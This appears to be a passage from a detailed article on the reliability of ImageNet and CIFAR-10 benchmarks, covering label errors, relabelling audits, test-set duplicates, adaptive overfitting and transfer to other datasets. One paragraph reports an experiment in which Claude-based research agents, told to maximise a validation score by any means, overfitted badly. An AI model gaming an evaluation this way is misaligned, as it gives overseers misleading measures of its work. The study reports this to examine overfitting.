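Other labels are correct but incomplete. One picture in the class "computer mouse" shows a cluttered desk with objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes, including a keyboard, a monitor, a printer and an iPod. If a classifier predicts "printer", the benchmark counts that as an error even though the picture contains a printer.

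Some classes also have no clear boundary between them. ImageNet has both "sunglasses" and "sunglass". WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, but Kisel and colleagues point out that this meaning got lost during collection and that both classes contain sunglasses. Recognising sunglasses perfectly doesn't help a classifier decide which of the two labels a picture has.

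The 20% estimate counts pictures with a second valid label as errors. Without them, the experts' figures imply that roughly 9% of ImageNet's labels are false, which would limit accuracy to about 91%, almost the same as the best scores. A perfect classifier would score below that limit, because it would also lose points whenever it named a different object in the picture from the one on the label.

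### How workers came to confirm bad labels

Tsipras and colleagues tested how well ImageNet's method of asking workers about one proposed class at a time filters out errors. They took 10,000 validation pictures, ten from each class, and collected about 14 possible labels for each picture, mostly from the predictions of ten networks. They then asked workers about each label separately. A label's selection frequency is the share of workers who accept it for a given picture. For nearly 40% of the pictures, some other label had a selection frequency at least as high as the ImageNet label's. Workers often accepted several labels, sometimes as many as ten, for a picture in which they saw only one object.

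Another group of workers saw the most popular labels side by side and chose one for each object. They selected far fewer labels, which means that much of the confusion came from how the task was set up. When workers would have accepted several labels for a picture, the one it got depended in effect on the search query.

The original workers also had to ignore other objects, and more than a fifth of the 10,000 pictures contained objects from at least two classes. In 650 of these, most of the new workers chose a main object that didn't match the label.

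Networks still predicted the ImageNet label for those 650 pictures much more often than if they had named one of the objects at random. For example, pictures labelled "pickelhaube" (a spiked German helmet) often show a more prominent military uniform. Searches for the helmet tend to find uniforms too, but searches for uniforms seldom find the helmet, so a network can learn that pictures with both are usually labelled "pickelhaube". Its score then rises because it can infer which search produced the picture, even though the label is true.

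For some pairs of overlapping classes, none of the networks that Tsipras and colleagues tested did much better than chance at choosing between the two labels.

### New labels for the same pictures

Beyer and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's validation set to find out whether recent gains on the benchmark reflected better recognition or better guessing of the labels. They started with label proposals from 19 models and kept six models, whose proposals covered 97% of the labels that experts had chosen for a sample of 256 images. They kept the original label where the models all agreed with it, which left 24,889 images to check. Five people judged the proposed labels for each image, seeing up to eight at a time.

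A statistical method combined the annotators' answers, accounting for each person's reliability. For animals, which often take expertise to identify, the original label counted as a sixth vote. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. The researchers discarded the other 3,163 pictures because they had no labels left.

Their new measure, ReaL accuracy (for "reassessed labels"), counts a model's first guess as correct if it matches any of the picture's new labels. Each extra point of ImageNet accuracy came with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the less accurate half of the models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half. A model that switches from "monitor" to "desktop computer" on a picture showing both can raise its score on the old labels but not on the new ones. So can a model that switches from one wrong answer to another that happens to match a false label. The drop from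 0.86 to 0.51 suggests that such changes made up a good part of the later gains in ImageNet accuracy.

The original ImageNet labels have a ReaL accuracy of 90.02%. Two models scored higher, Noisy Student with 90.55% and BiT-L with 90.54%, and a combination of three models reached 91.20%. BiT-L may have had an advantage because it was one of the six models that proposed the ReaL labels. Noisy Student was not one of the six, but it was still correct on about 250 more images than the original labels were.

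Beyer and colleagues also calculated how often a classifier would match the original label if it chose at random among each image's valid labels. For "desktop computer" the rate would be 29.9%, since most of those pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Noisy Student matched the original label 71.1% of the time, and the much older VGG-16 matched it 60.0% of the time. They conclude that the best models have overfitted to biases in the labels.

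Networks could gain part of this advantage simply by naming the most prominent object, as a person would, whereas a random choice ignores prominence. But this can't account for all of it, because the networks still favoured the label in Tsipras and colleagues' 650 pictures, where people chose a different main object.

### Whether label errors change the rankings

The ranking of 34 ImageNet models stayed largely the same when Northcutt and colleagues corrected or removed the bad labels they had found. It changed greatly only on the 1,428 pictures for which most workers had agreed on a different label. On those pictures, correcting the labels moved the small network ResNet-18 from last place to first and the large network NASNet from first to 29th. If such pictures made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

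Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at learning every pattern in the labels, including the systematic mistakes. That is plausible, but the reversal is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because the researchers used a ResNet-50's predictions to flag these labels, and the corrected label is always the one those predictions suggested. Networks that resemble ResNet-50 therefore have an advantage on these pictures, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second. The researchers saw a similar reversal among 13 CIFAR-10 networks, but on only 18 pictures.

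### The mistakes that remain

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every remaining mistake of ViT-3B, a vision transformer with three billion parameters and an ImageNet accuracy of 89.5%. They used 20,000 validation pictures for which an earlier team had already collected multiple labels. ViT-3B scored 96.3% on these, which left 676 apparent mistakes. Five reviewers went through them all, sometimes in great detail. To check whether a yellow car was a taxi, they identified the city from a bridge in the background and looked up what its taxis look like. (It was a taxi.)

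They decided that 298 of the 676 answers, or 44%, were acceptable, unclear or in conflict with a faulty label. They classed 41% of the other 378 as major mistakes, which a person who knew the classes would find obviously wrong. In one, the model mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. In 64% of the 378 mistakes, the model confused two similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. Another 14% were spurious correlations, in which the model seems to have relied on the surroundings. For example, it answered "dishwasher" for a picture without one, and eight of the ten most similar training pictures showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view.

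After the review, ViT-3B's accuracy rose to 97.9%. But this kind of review is likely to overstate a model's accuracy, because it covers only pictures where the model's prediction differs from the label. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they never examined pictures where the label was wrong and every model predicted that same label. Those pictures would show whether models have learned ImageNet's mistakes. Beyer and colleagues' method has the same gap, because they kept any label that matched every model's prediction.

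### What the latest audits mean for the top scores

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures from scratch. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes, wrote definitions based on what the pictures actually show, and drew boxes around the objects that stood out. They rejected about 12% of the original labels, including those for the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the pictures had more than one valid label, compared with 15% in Beyer and colleagues' version, partly because the annotators at first labelled even tiny objects.

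If 12% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier can score at most 88%, and the best models score higher than that. To reach its 91.00%, CoCa would have to predict the wrong label for at least a quarter of the mislabeled images, matching the label in the dataset each time.

For some models the number can be worked out directly. In the 2026 study of chatbot-style models, Kisel used an earlier version of the new labels, covering 625 classes, and reported how often each model matched the old label, the new labels and both. Subtracting the last figure from the first gives the share of pictures on which a model repeated a label that the annotators had replaced. They had replaced 2,972 labels:

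| Model | Score on old labels | Score on new labels | Replaced labels it repeated | Replaced labels it got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 90.0% | 61% | 28% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.2% | 88.9% | 58% | 29% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 84.1% | 87.1% | 48% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% | 38% | 38% |

EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 trained on ImageNet's labels, while SigLIP 2 trained on captioned images and GPT-4o is a general chatbot model. EVA-02 repeated the old label more than twice as often as it gave a new one. The repeated old labels account for 5.8 points of its 90.1% score.

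Not all of this is exploitation. GPT-4o was not trained specifically to reproduce ImageNet's labels, yet it repeated 38% of the replaced ones, so many of the mistakes must be natural. The new labels also contain errors. When annotators rechecked difficult pictures where GPT-4o disagreed with them, they adopted its answer or added it to their own about half the time. EVA-02 and the original label were probably both right about some of the 2,972 pictures. The difference between EVA-02 and GPT-4o is a better measure of what training on ImageNet's labels adds, although EVA-02 is also the stronger classifier overall.

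Kisel's 625 classes leave out most wild animals, whose labels can be especially inaccurate. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes an audit in which ecologists helped check 269 classes, mostly of wild animals. Overall, 12% of the labels were wrong, but in some classes more than 90% were. An expert who checked the weasel family for Kisel and colleagues found that only one of the 50 validation pictures labelled "black-footed ferret" shows that species. Most of the others show domestic ferrets.

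Small differences between top scores are therefore weak evidence of which model recognises objects better. CoCa leads EVA-02 by 0.94 points on CodeSOTA's leaderboard, or 470 images, while about 6,000 validation labels are in dispute. EfficientNetV2 beats the largest SigLIP 2 by 0.3 points on the old labels but loses by 0.8 points on Volkov and colleagues' new ones. Larger leads are more likely to survive a change of labels. EVA-02 came first on both sets, although its lead shrank from 1.5 points to 0.9 over EfficientNet-L2 and from 19 points to 14 over the chatbot model GPT-5.4.

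The new labels don't settle the order of the top models either. Volkov and colleagues' annotators were not wildlife experts, and they saw suggestions from a CLIP model, so the labels may favour models of that type. Earlier relabellings also differ from each other. Of the validation pictures, 57% had been checked by more than one study, but all the studies agreed on only 33% of the full set.

### Copies of test pictures in the training data

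If a test picture also appears in the training set, a classifier can get it right by memory. Krizhevsky's team removed exact duplicates from CIFAR-10, but near copies remained, such as the same photograph with different colours or cropping. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) used a network to find the most similar training picture for each test picture, and one annotator then judged the pairs. They found 286 test pictures with a near copy in the training set and 39 duplicates within the test set, or 3.25% of the test set in all. (Recht and colleagues put the share with near copies in the training set at 8%.) ResNet-110, a convolutional network, classified all 286 correctly but misclassified 5.3% of the whole test set.

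Barz and Denzler replaced all 325 pictures with new ones from Tiny Images and retested six networks. The error rate rose by 0.41 percentage points on average. Only two networks, which had been 0.01 points apart, swapped places in the ranking.

The effect of the copies is probably even smaller than 0.41 points. ResNet-110 made 526 mistakes on the original test set, few or none of them on the duplicates. If Barz and Denzler had only removed the duplicates, its error rate would have risen from 5.26% to about 5.4%. They replaced them instead, and it rose to 5.77%, so the model got about 51 of the 325 new pictures wrong, or 16%. The replacements must have been much harder than the average CIFAR-10 picture.

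Extra training data can contain more copies of test images. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) reports removing about 24,000 duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images from Tiny Images before training on it. But *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which introduced BiT-L, reports that removing near-duplicates from several test sets barely changed the results.

On ImageNet, exact copies lower the score. The training set contains copies of 797 validation pictures, and Vasudevan and colleagues noticed that every copy has a different label from the original. ImageNet's makers apparently removed duplicates within each class but not between classes. ResNet-50 got only 27% of these pictures right, but 40% when the researchers retrained it without the copies. Its accuracy on the whole validation set stayed at 76.0%. Kisel and colleagues instead left exact duplicates out of the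 test, which raised EfficientNetV2's accuracy from 85.6% to 86.6%, a larger difference than CoCa's lead over EVA-02.

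## Whether years of reuse have overfitted the test sets

Researchers have scored models on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images since 2009 and on the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images since 2012. They see each result before deciding what to try next. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that a test score stops being a fair estimate once a researcher uses the first model's score to design a second. This problem, called adaptive overfitting, inflates scores and could mean that part of the progress reported on the two benchmarks never happened.

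### How luck and feedback inflate a score

Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 95% and make independent errors on 10,000 test pictures. Each score then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.22 \text{ points}$$

The best of 100 such scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors too high, or about 95.5%. Publishing only that score overstates the model's accuracy by half a point, although all 100 models are equally good. The overstatement grows slowly with the number of models, and even the best of a million would score only about 96.1%.

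Feedback can do much more damage. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a competition with two classes and hidden labels. The attacker submits random lists of labels, keeps those that score better than 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each picture. With 10,000 pictures and 1,000 random lists, the kept lists match the hidden labels about 50.4% of the time, and the vote combines these small advantages into a score of about 57%. On new pictures, the final list would still score 50%. The best single random list would score only about 51.6% on the original pictures.

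According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019), when $k$ models are tested on $n$ pictures, the error from luck is of the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ if nobody uses the scores to design the models. A simple strategy that does use the scores can inflate one by as much as $\sqrt{k/n}$. That strategy submits random labels, which is not how researchers develop image classifiers, so the theory doesn't establish where ordinary research falls between these two rates.

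### New pictures from the old sources

To measure how much reuse had inflated scores, Recht and colleagues built new test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Nobody could have tuned the existing models to these new images.

To build CIFAR-10.1, Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 picture back to its search term in Tiny Images. The 25 most common terms in each class covered more than 95% of the dataset. One researcher took the students' role, looking at the CIFAR-10 pictures for a term and choosing similar ones from the unused results. A second researcher reviewed the roughly 9,000 candidates and removed unclear ones. The team sampled about 2,000 pictures so that each term had the same share as in CIFAR-10, and removed near copies of CIFAR-10 pictures. They kept the set small because a larger one might have used up the good candidates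 and left only odd ones.

ImageNet-V2 contains ten Flickr pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, uploaded in roughly the same period as the original pictures. Mechanical Turk workers judged the candidates in a task modelled on ImageNet's.

If $S'$ is the new test set and $\mathcal{D}'$ the distribution it comes from, the change in a model's error rate has three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{generalization gap}}$$

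The adaptivity gap is the effect of adaptive overfitting. The distribution gap arises if the new pictures differ systematically from the old ones, for example because the new annotators were less strict. The generalization gap is ordinary sampling error, about one point either way for test sets of this size. Recht and colleagues couldn't separate the first two gaps using one model's scores, so they tested dozens of models from different years.

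### Lower scores in almost the same order

Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress. The table shows some of the results. Random features and Fisher vectors are methods that predate deep convolutional networks.

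| Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| **ImageNet** | | | |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

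The ranking hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and the best ImageNet model slipped to third behind models that had been within half a point of it. Straight lines fit the results well:

$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7\%$$

$$\text{ImageNet:}\quad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

On CIFAR-10, a model that improves from 93% to 98% on the old pictures should therefore gain nearly 8.5 points on the new ones. This slope above 1 is the main evidence against adaptive overfitting. Later models came after more years of tuning on the same test pictures, so if tuning had produced part of their gains, that part would vanish on new pictures and the slope would tend to fall below 1. In the worst case, accuracy on the new pictures would have stopped rising.

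However, harder pictures can push the slope above 1 by themselves, and this could hide some overfitting. Recht and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple model in which each picture has a difficulty $\tau$ and each classifier a skill $s$. The classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy is

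$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Making all the pictures harder by the same amount then lowers $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$ equally for every classifier. In Recht and colleagues' summary table, it falls by 0.42 to 0.47 for all seven CIFAR-10 models, whether they started at 86% or 98% accuracy, so a uniform increase in difficulty is enough to produce the slope of 1.7. For the eight ImageNet models, it falls by 0.31 to 0.36, and slightly more for the better ones. That difference amounts to between 1 and 1.5 percentage points of accuracy for the best models, and could be due to chance, a change in how much the pictures vary in difficulty, or slight overfitting.

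### Inflation that affects every model equally

The slopes can't rule out overfitting that raises every model's score by the same amount. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that testing for it would probably require a hidden set of images from the original collection. As far as they know, nobody kept such a set for either dataset.

One of their follow-up experiments comes close to such a test for CIFAR-10. They divided the 50,000 training pictures into five parts, then held out each part in turn for testing and trained on the other four plus the official test pictures. The held-out pictures come from the same distribution as the official test set because Krizhevsky's team had split a single pool at random.

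| Network | Official test set | Five held-out parts |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 93.6% | 93.5–94.0% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.7% | 96.0–96.5% |
| Shake-Shake | 97.1% | 97.2–97.4% |

The networks did slightly better on the held-out pictures than on the official test pictures, though they should have done worse if researchers had fitted these designs to the test set. The experiment covers only three networks, and researchers often tune on part of the training set, so the held-out pictures were not completely fresh. Still, the result makes it unlikely that overfitting raises CIFAR-10 scores by a constant amount of even one point.

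Most of the drop on CIFAR-10.1 must then come from the distribution gap, but Recht and colleagues couldn't find out what makes the new pictures harder. Networks they trained to tell the old and new test pictures apart were right at most 53.1% of the time, little better than guessing. Nine graduate students classified the pictures that were hardest for models about as accurately in the new test set as in the old one. The old test set contains near copies of training pictures, but these explain only about 0.6 points of the drop for a typical network.

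### How strictly the annotators chose the pictures

On ImageNet, a more plausible cause involves selection frequency, the share of workers who accepted a picture's label. Recht and colleagues recorded it for each picture, then drew three test sets from the same Flickr candidates. They built MatchedFrequency, used for the main results, to match the selection frequencies of the original validation pictures, which averaged 0.71. Threshold0.7 contains pictures that at least 70% of workers accepted, and TopImages contains the ten most accepted pictures in each class.

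| Version | Average change in top-1 accuracy | Average change in top-5 accuracy | Average selection frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopImages | +2.1 | +1.8 | 0.93 |
| Threshold0.7 | −3.2 | −1.2 | 0.85 |
| MatchedFrequency | −11.8 | −8.2 | 0.73 |

The researchers reviewed all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels, but average top-1 accuracy still differs by 14 points between the hardest and the easiest version. That is about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and networks built to match it. An ImageNet score therefore depends heavily on how much agreement the collectors required before accepting a picture. Models also score higher on TopImages than on the original test set, the one they would have overfitted.

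This makes the 11.8-point drop on MatchedFrequency puzzling, because its selection frequencies seemed to match the original ones, and even to be slightly higher.

### Two piles of coins

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the match was less close than it appeared. They compare the problem to matching coins from two piles, where the coins in pile A always land heads and the coins in pile B are fair. Someone who wants coins from B that resemble those in A flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time, about one in 1,024. These coins match pile A on the recorded flips, but they will land heads only about half the time over the next ten. The mistake can't be detected from the recorded flips, because those flips were used to select the coins.

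ImageNet's original pictures are like pile A, since they had already passed a vote, and the Flickr candidates are like pile B, since many of them were poor. About ten workers judged each picture. If a candidate got a high selection frequency, there was a good chance that it had been lucky and that other workers would have accepted it less often. An original picture with the same measured frequency was less likely to owe it to luck. Matching the measured frequencies therefore produced a new test set with lower true frequencies than the original pictures had. This is the same error as trusting the measured score of the best of 100 equal models, but here it made the new test set harder instead of making a model look better.

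In a simplified version of the problem, Engstrom and colleagues show that the new set is a mixture of what the researchers wanted and unfiltered candidates:

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of workers per picture, each $p$ is a distribution of true selection frequencies, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the candidates. If $\alpha = \beta = 2$, for illustration, unfiltered candidates make up 29% of the mixture with ten workers and 9% with 40.

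Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was less recognisable after all. They paid workers more and screened them for reliability, which probably explains why both figures are higher than Recht and colleagues'. But they also found the bias in the original data. When they selected pictures using five workers' votes and checked them against the other workers' votes, the first five votes overestimated the selection frequency by two to three percentage points.

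They estimated what models would score on the new pictures if the true selection frequencies matched. Using the 40 votes directly reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, but 40 votes are noisy. Correcting for that noise with a statistical model reduced the drop to 3.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.5. Selection frequency thus accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 points.

The remaining 3.6 points could include the effects of adaptive overfitting, other differences between the pictures, and further bias. For example, the workers who first built ImageNet and those who judged the pictures years later had both approved the original pictures, but only the later workers had approved the new ones. Unless the new pictures are easier in some other respect, 3.6 points is a rough upper estimate of how much overfitting has inflated the average ImageNet score.

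The correction also lowers the slope from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of error of 0.09, so there is no longer clear evidence that progress is faster on the new pictures. A slope of 1 means that gains on the old pictures carry over in full. But the margin extends down to 0.92, so overfitting could account for up to 8% of the gains on ImageNet.

### Tuning on the test set deliberately

Researchers can also measure overfitting by deliberately choosing networks by their test accuracy. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) pooled all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and repeatedly drew new training, validation and test sets from them. For each of eight network designs, they trained networks with 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the random starting point. They then compared the test accuracy of the network that did best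 on the validation set with that of the network that did best on the test set. They repeated this procedure 30 times per design.

Choosing networks on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on average, less than the 0.21 to 0.29 points by which a design's result typically varied between repetitions. The gain was also smaller than the roughly 0.4 points expected from luck when picking the best of thirty equally good networks with independent errors. On CIFAR-10.1, the networks tuned on the test set were no better than those tuned on the validation set, so the small gain was not a real improvement.

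The ranking of the eight designs stayed the same when all were tuned on the test set. But the designs were mostly too far apart for a tenth of a point to change their order, so Fregonara and colleagues don't count the CIFAR-10 result as evidence that rankings are safe from such tuning. Random search is also a mild form of reuse, because no trial depends on the results of earlier ones. The experiment shows that one team's routine tuning does little harm, but not how much thousands of teams can overfit by building on each other's published scores.

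### Why there is so little overfitting

Blum and Hardt suggest one reason. They designed a leaderboard, the Ladder, that announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin $\eta$, and otherwise repeats the old best. Each record makes the next one harder to reach, so the leaderboard reveals very little about the hidden labels. With $k$ submissions and $n$ labels, its error is at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, however people use the feedback. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who check only whether a new model scores well above the previous best are in effect already using the Ladder.

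It is hard to know how many researchers behave this way, but a recent experiment with AI systems makes the idea more plausible. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had research agents built on the language model Claude develop models for eight tasks, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classification. In one condition the agents saw every validation score, and in the other they learned only whether a model had beaten the best so far. The agents did as well or slightly better on unseen data with only this one bit of feedback, so they had little use for the exact scores that an attacker would need.

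The agents also found strategies that were easy to describe. A fresh agent that received only the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) came close to or beat the original result in 38 of 41 cases. A description that short can't hold the details of thousands of validation pictures. When Bertran and colleagues instead gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score by any means, the agents overfitted badly, and fresh agents couldn't reproduce the gains from a description. The experiment measures only what the agents' own search added, because the agents already knew many recipes that people had developed on these benchmarks.

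The Ladder's protection depends on having a single ranking. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection can weaken when a benchmark reports several criteria, because many more submissions can then be the best under some weighting of them. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet each report one accuracy figure, so this problem does not arise for them.

Another reason is that the models tend to fail on the same pictures. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of pictures, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. When models share errors, a lucky draw of test pictures helps all of them, so picking the best one gains little. Networks from an automated search on CIFAR-10 averaged 96.8% accuracy and 97.5% agreement. On 10,000 pictures, the luckiest of 100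 equally accurate networks with that much agreement would score about 0.28 percentage points above its true accuracy, compared with 0.44 if their errors were independent.

Luck alone would have done little harm on ImageNet even if the models had not been similar. By the standard calculation, researchers could score about 257,000 models on the validation set and still expect every score to be within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy, provided they had chosen all the models before seeing any scores. Mania and colleagues calculate that similarity raises this number about fourfold. The increase matters more when researchers choose models in response to earlier scores, because the calculation must then include every model they might have tried if the scores had been different.

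Vitaly Feldman, Roy Frostig and Moritz Hardt propose a third reason in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). An attacker has to work out the hidden labels from accuracy figures, which is harder with many classes because a random guess is rarely right. Their theory assumes that the attacker starts with no knowledge of the labels. Real researchers have good classifiers, which may narrow the 1,000 ImageNet classes down to a few plausible ones for each picture. The paper's experiments explore attacks that use such knowledge. The number of classes can't be the main reason for both datasets, since CIFAR-10 has only ten and shows no more overfitting than ImageNet.

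These explanations are compatible, and Mania and colleagues expect the full answer to combine them. The evidence for similarity is the most direct, because they measured similarity in published models.

### Competitions with a hidden second test set

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, avoids the main weakness of the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. It splits each competition's test data into two parts, one that competitors are scored on throughout the competition and one that decides the final ranking. Because both parts come from the same test data, their distributions should differ little, if at all, and even inflation that affects every model equally would show up as a difference between each model's two scores.

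In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two sets of results for more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Bertran and colleagues summarise the study as finding little evidence of substantial overfitting. Kaggle competitions are much shorter than the history of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so they can't show what a decade of reuse does. But they cover many kinds of data, and prize money gives competitors a reason to exploit the visible scores. Also in 2019, Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou released new test pictures for MNIST, a much older collection of handwritten digits. Mania and colleagues report that Yadav and Bottou observed no overfitting.

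### Regularities that the new pictures share

A model can pass all these tests and still rely on shortcuts. A shortcut that works throughout the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ lowers $L_S$ and $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ equally, so it adds nothing to the adaptivity gap.

Recht and colleagues deliberately preserved many such regularities in the new test sets. They gave each search term the same share of CIFAR-10.1 as it has in CIFAR-10, because a different mix would have changed the task. The most common search term for CIFAR-10's airplanes is "stealth bomber", and pictures found with the term "fire truck" are mostly red. Labeling red vehicles "truck" therefore helps a network about as much on the new pictures as on the old ones. Ships from the same search results will also mostly be on water.

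Patterns invisible to people also seem to carry over to the new test pictures. Recht and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, which reduces reliance on these non-robust features. Its accuracy on the new pictures, plotted against its accuracy on the old ones, fell almost exactly on the same line as that of ordinary networks. If the features had been peculiar to the old pictures, ordinary networks should have lost more accuracy on the new ones than this network did.

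Shared shortcuts might help explain why reusing the test sets has done so little harm. Mania and colleagues leave open why image classifiers are so similar. If many of them rely on the same backgrounds and textures, they will tend to fail on the same pictures, such as a ship in dry dock. This agreement makes it harder to raise the test score by picking whichever model got lucky.

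## What a high score predicts outside the dataset

People infer at least three things from a high ImageNet score. The first is that a model that beats another on ImageNet will also beat it on other pictures. The second is that a model with 90% accuracy on ImageNet will be right about 90% of the time elsewhere. The third, and strongest, is that the model recognises objects as people do.

Each claim is about something beyond the test, which the test may or may not measure. Psychologists call this a construct, and intelligence is the classic example. A score has construct validity if it measures the construct. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe two ways a test can fall short. It can leave out part of the ability, as ImageNet does by showing mostly large objects, or something outside the ability, such as the grass behind the whippets, can affect the score. They adopt the view that validity belongs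 to an interpretation of a score rather than to the test. On that view, the same ImageNet score can be good evidence for one of these claims and poor evidence for another.

### Rankings on other web photographs

Researchers often take a network trained on ImageNet and adapt it to another task. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested whether networks with higher ImageNet accuracy are better starting points. They evaluated 16 convolutional networks, with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8%, on 12 other datasets, including CIFAR-10 and collections of pet, food and car images.

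| How they used each network | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Kept it fixed and trained a simple classifier on its last internal layer | 0.99 |
| Trained the whole network further on the new dataset | 0.96 |
| Trained the same design from scratch on the new dataset | 0.55 |

These correlations use each network's average over the 12 datasets, which hides a lot of variation. When the networks were trained from scratch, the correlation was 0.86 on the five larger datasets but 0.29 (not statistically significant) on the seven with fewer than 10,000 images.

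The 0.99 correlation also depended on training all 16 networks on ImageNet in the same way. When Kornblith and colleagues used publicly available versions as fixed networks, they found no significant correlation. The cause was a handful of training settings, such as dropout, that many developers had adopted. These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but usually for the better, so anyone competing for the last half point would have kept them. On other datasets, they made the fixed networks worse by about as much as the difference between the best and worst of the 16. They mattered much less when the whole network was trained further.

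Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, asked whether the same models would have won on a very different dataset. They built one from LAION-5B, which contains more than five billion captioned web images. ImageNot has 1,000 classes with 1,000 training images each, like ImageNet, but its classes, such as "cleats" and "batter", do not appear in ImageNet. A program chose the images by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. A network could tell ImageNot pictures from ImageNet pictures 97% of the time.

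Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known designs, ranging from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, from scratch on ImageNot. They set the same tuning budget for every design in advance so that they couldn't nudge the results towards the order they expected. The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was lower, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the best design scored about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet on both datasets.

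Nine designs would fall into a given order by chance only once in 362,880 tries. But these nine cover a decade of progress and many differ widely in performance, so the result is weaker evidence about designs that perform similarly. Salaudeen and Hardt also chose designs partly for their popularity in public model libraries, which favours designs that people had already found useful outside ImageNet.

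### Rankings on pictures that don't come from the web

All 12 of Kornblith and colleagues' datasets came from the web, often through Flickr or Google searches, and so did ImageNot. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) tested 19 networks on six datasets that people had collected for a practical purpose. Each network was trained first on ImageNet and then further on each dataset, with extensive tuning. The table covers the networks with at least 70% accuracy on ImageNet. The last column gives the expected gain on each dataset, on a scale of 0 to 100, for each extra point of ImageNet accuracy.

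| Task | Correlation | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|
| Animals photographed by automatic cameras | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma in photographs of skin | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

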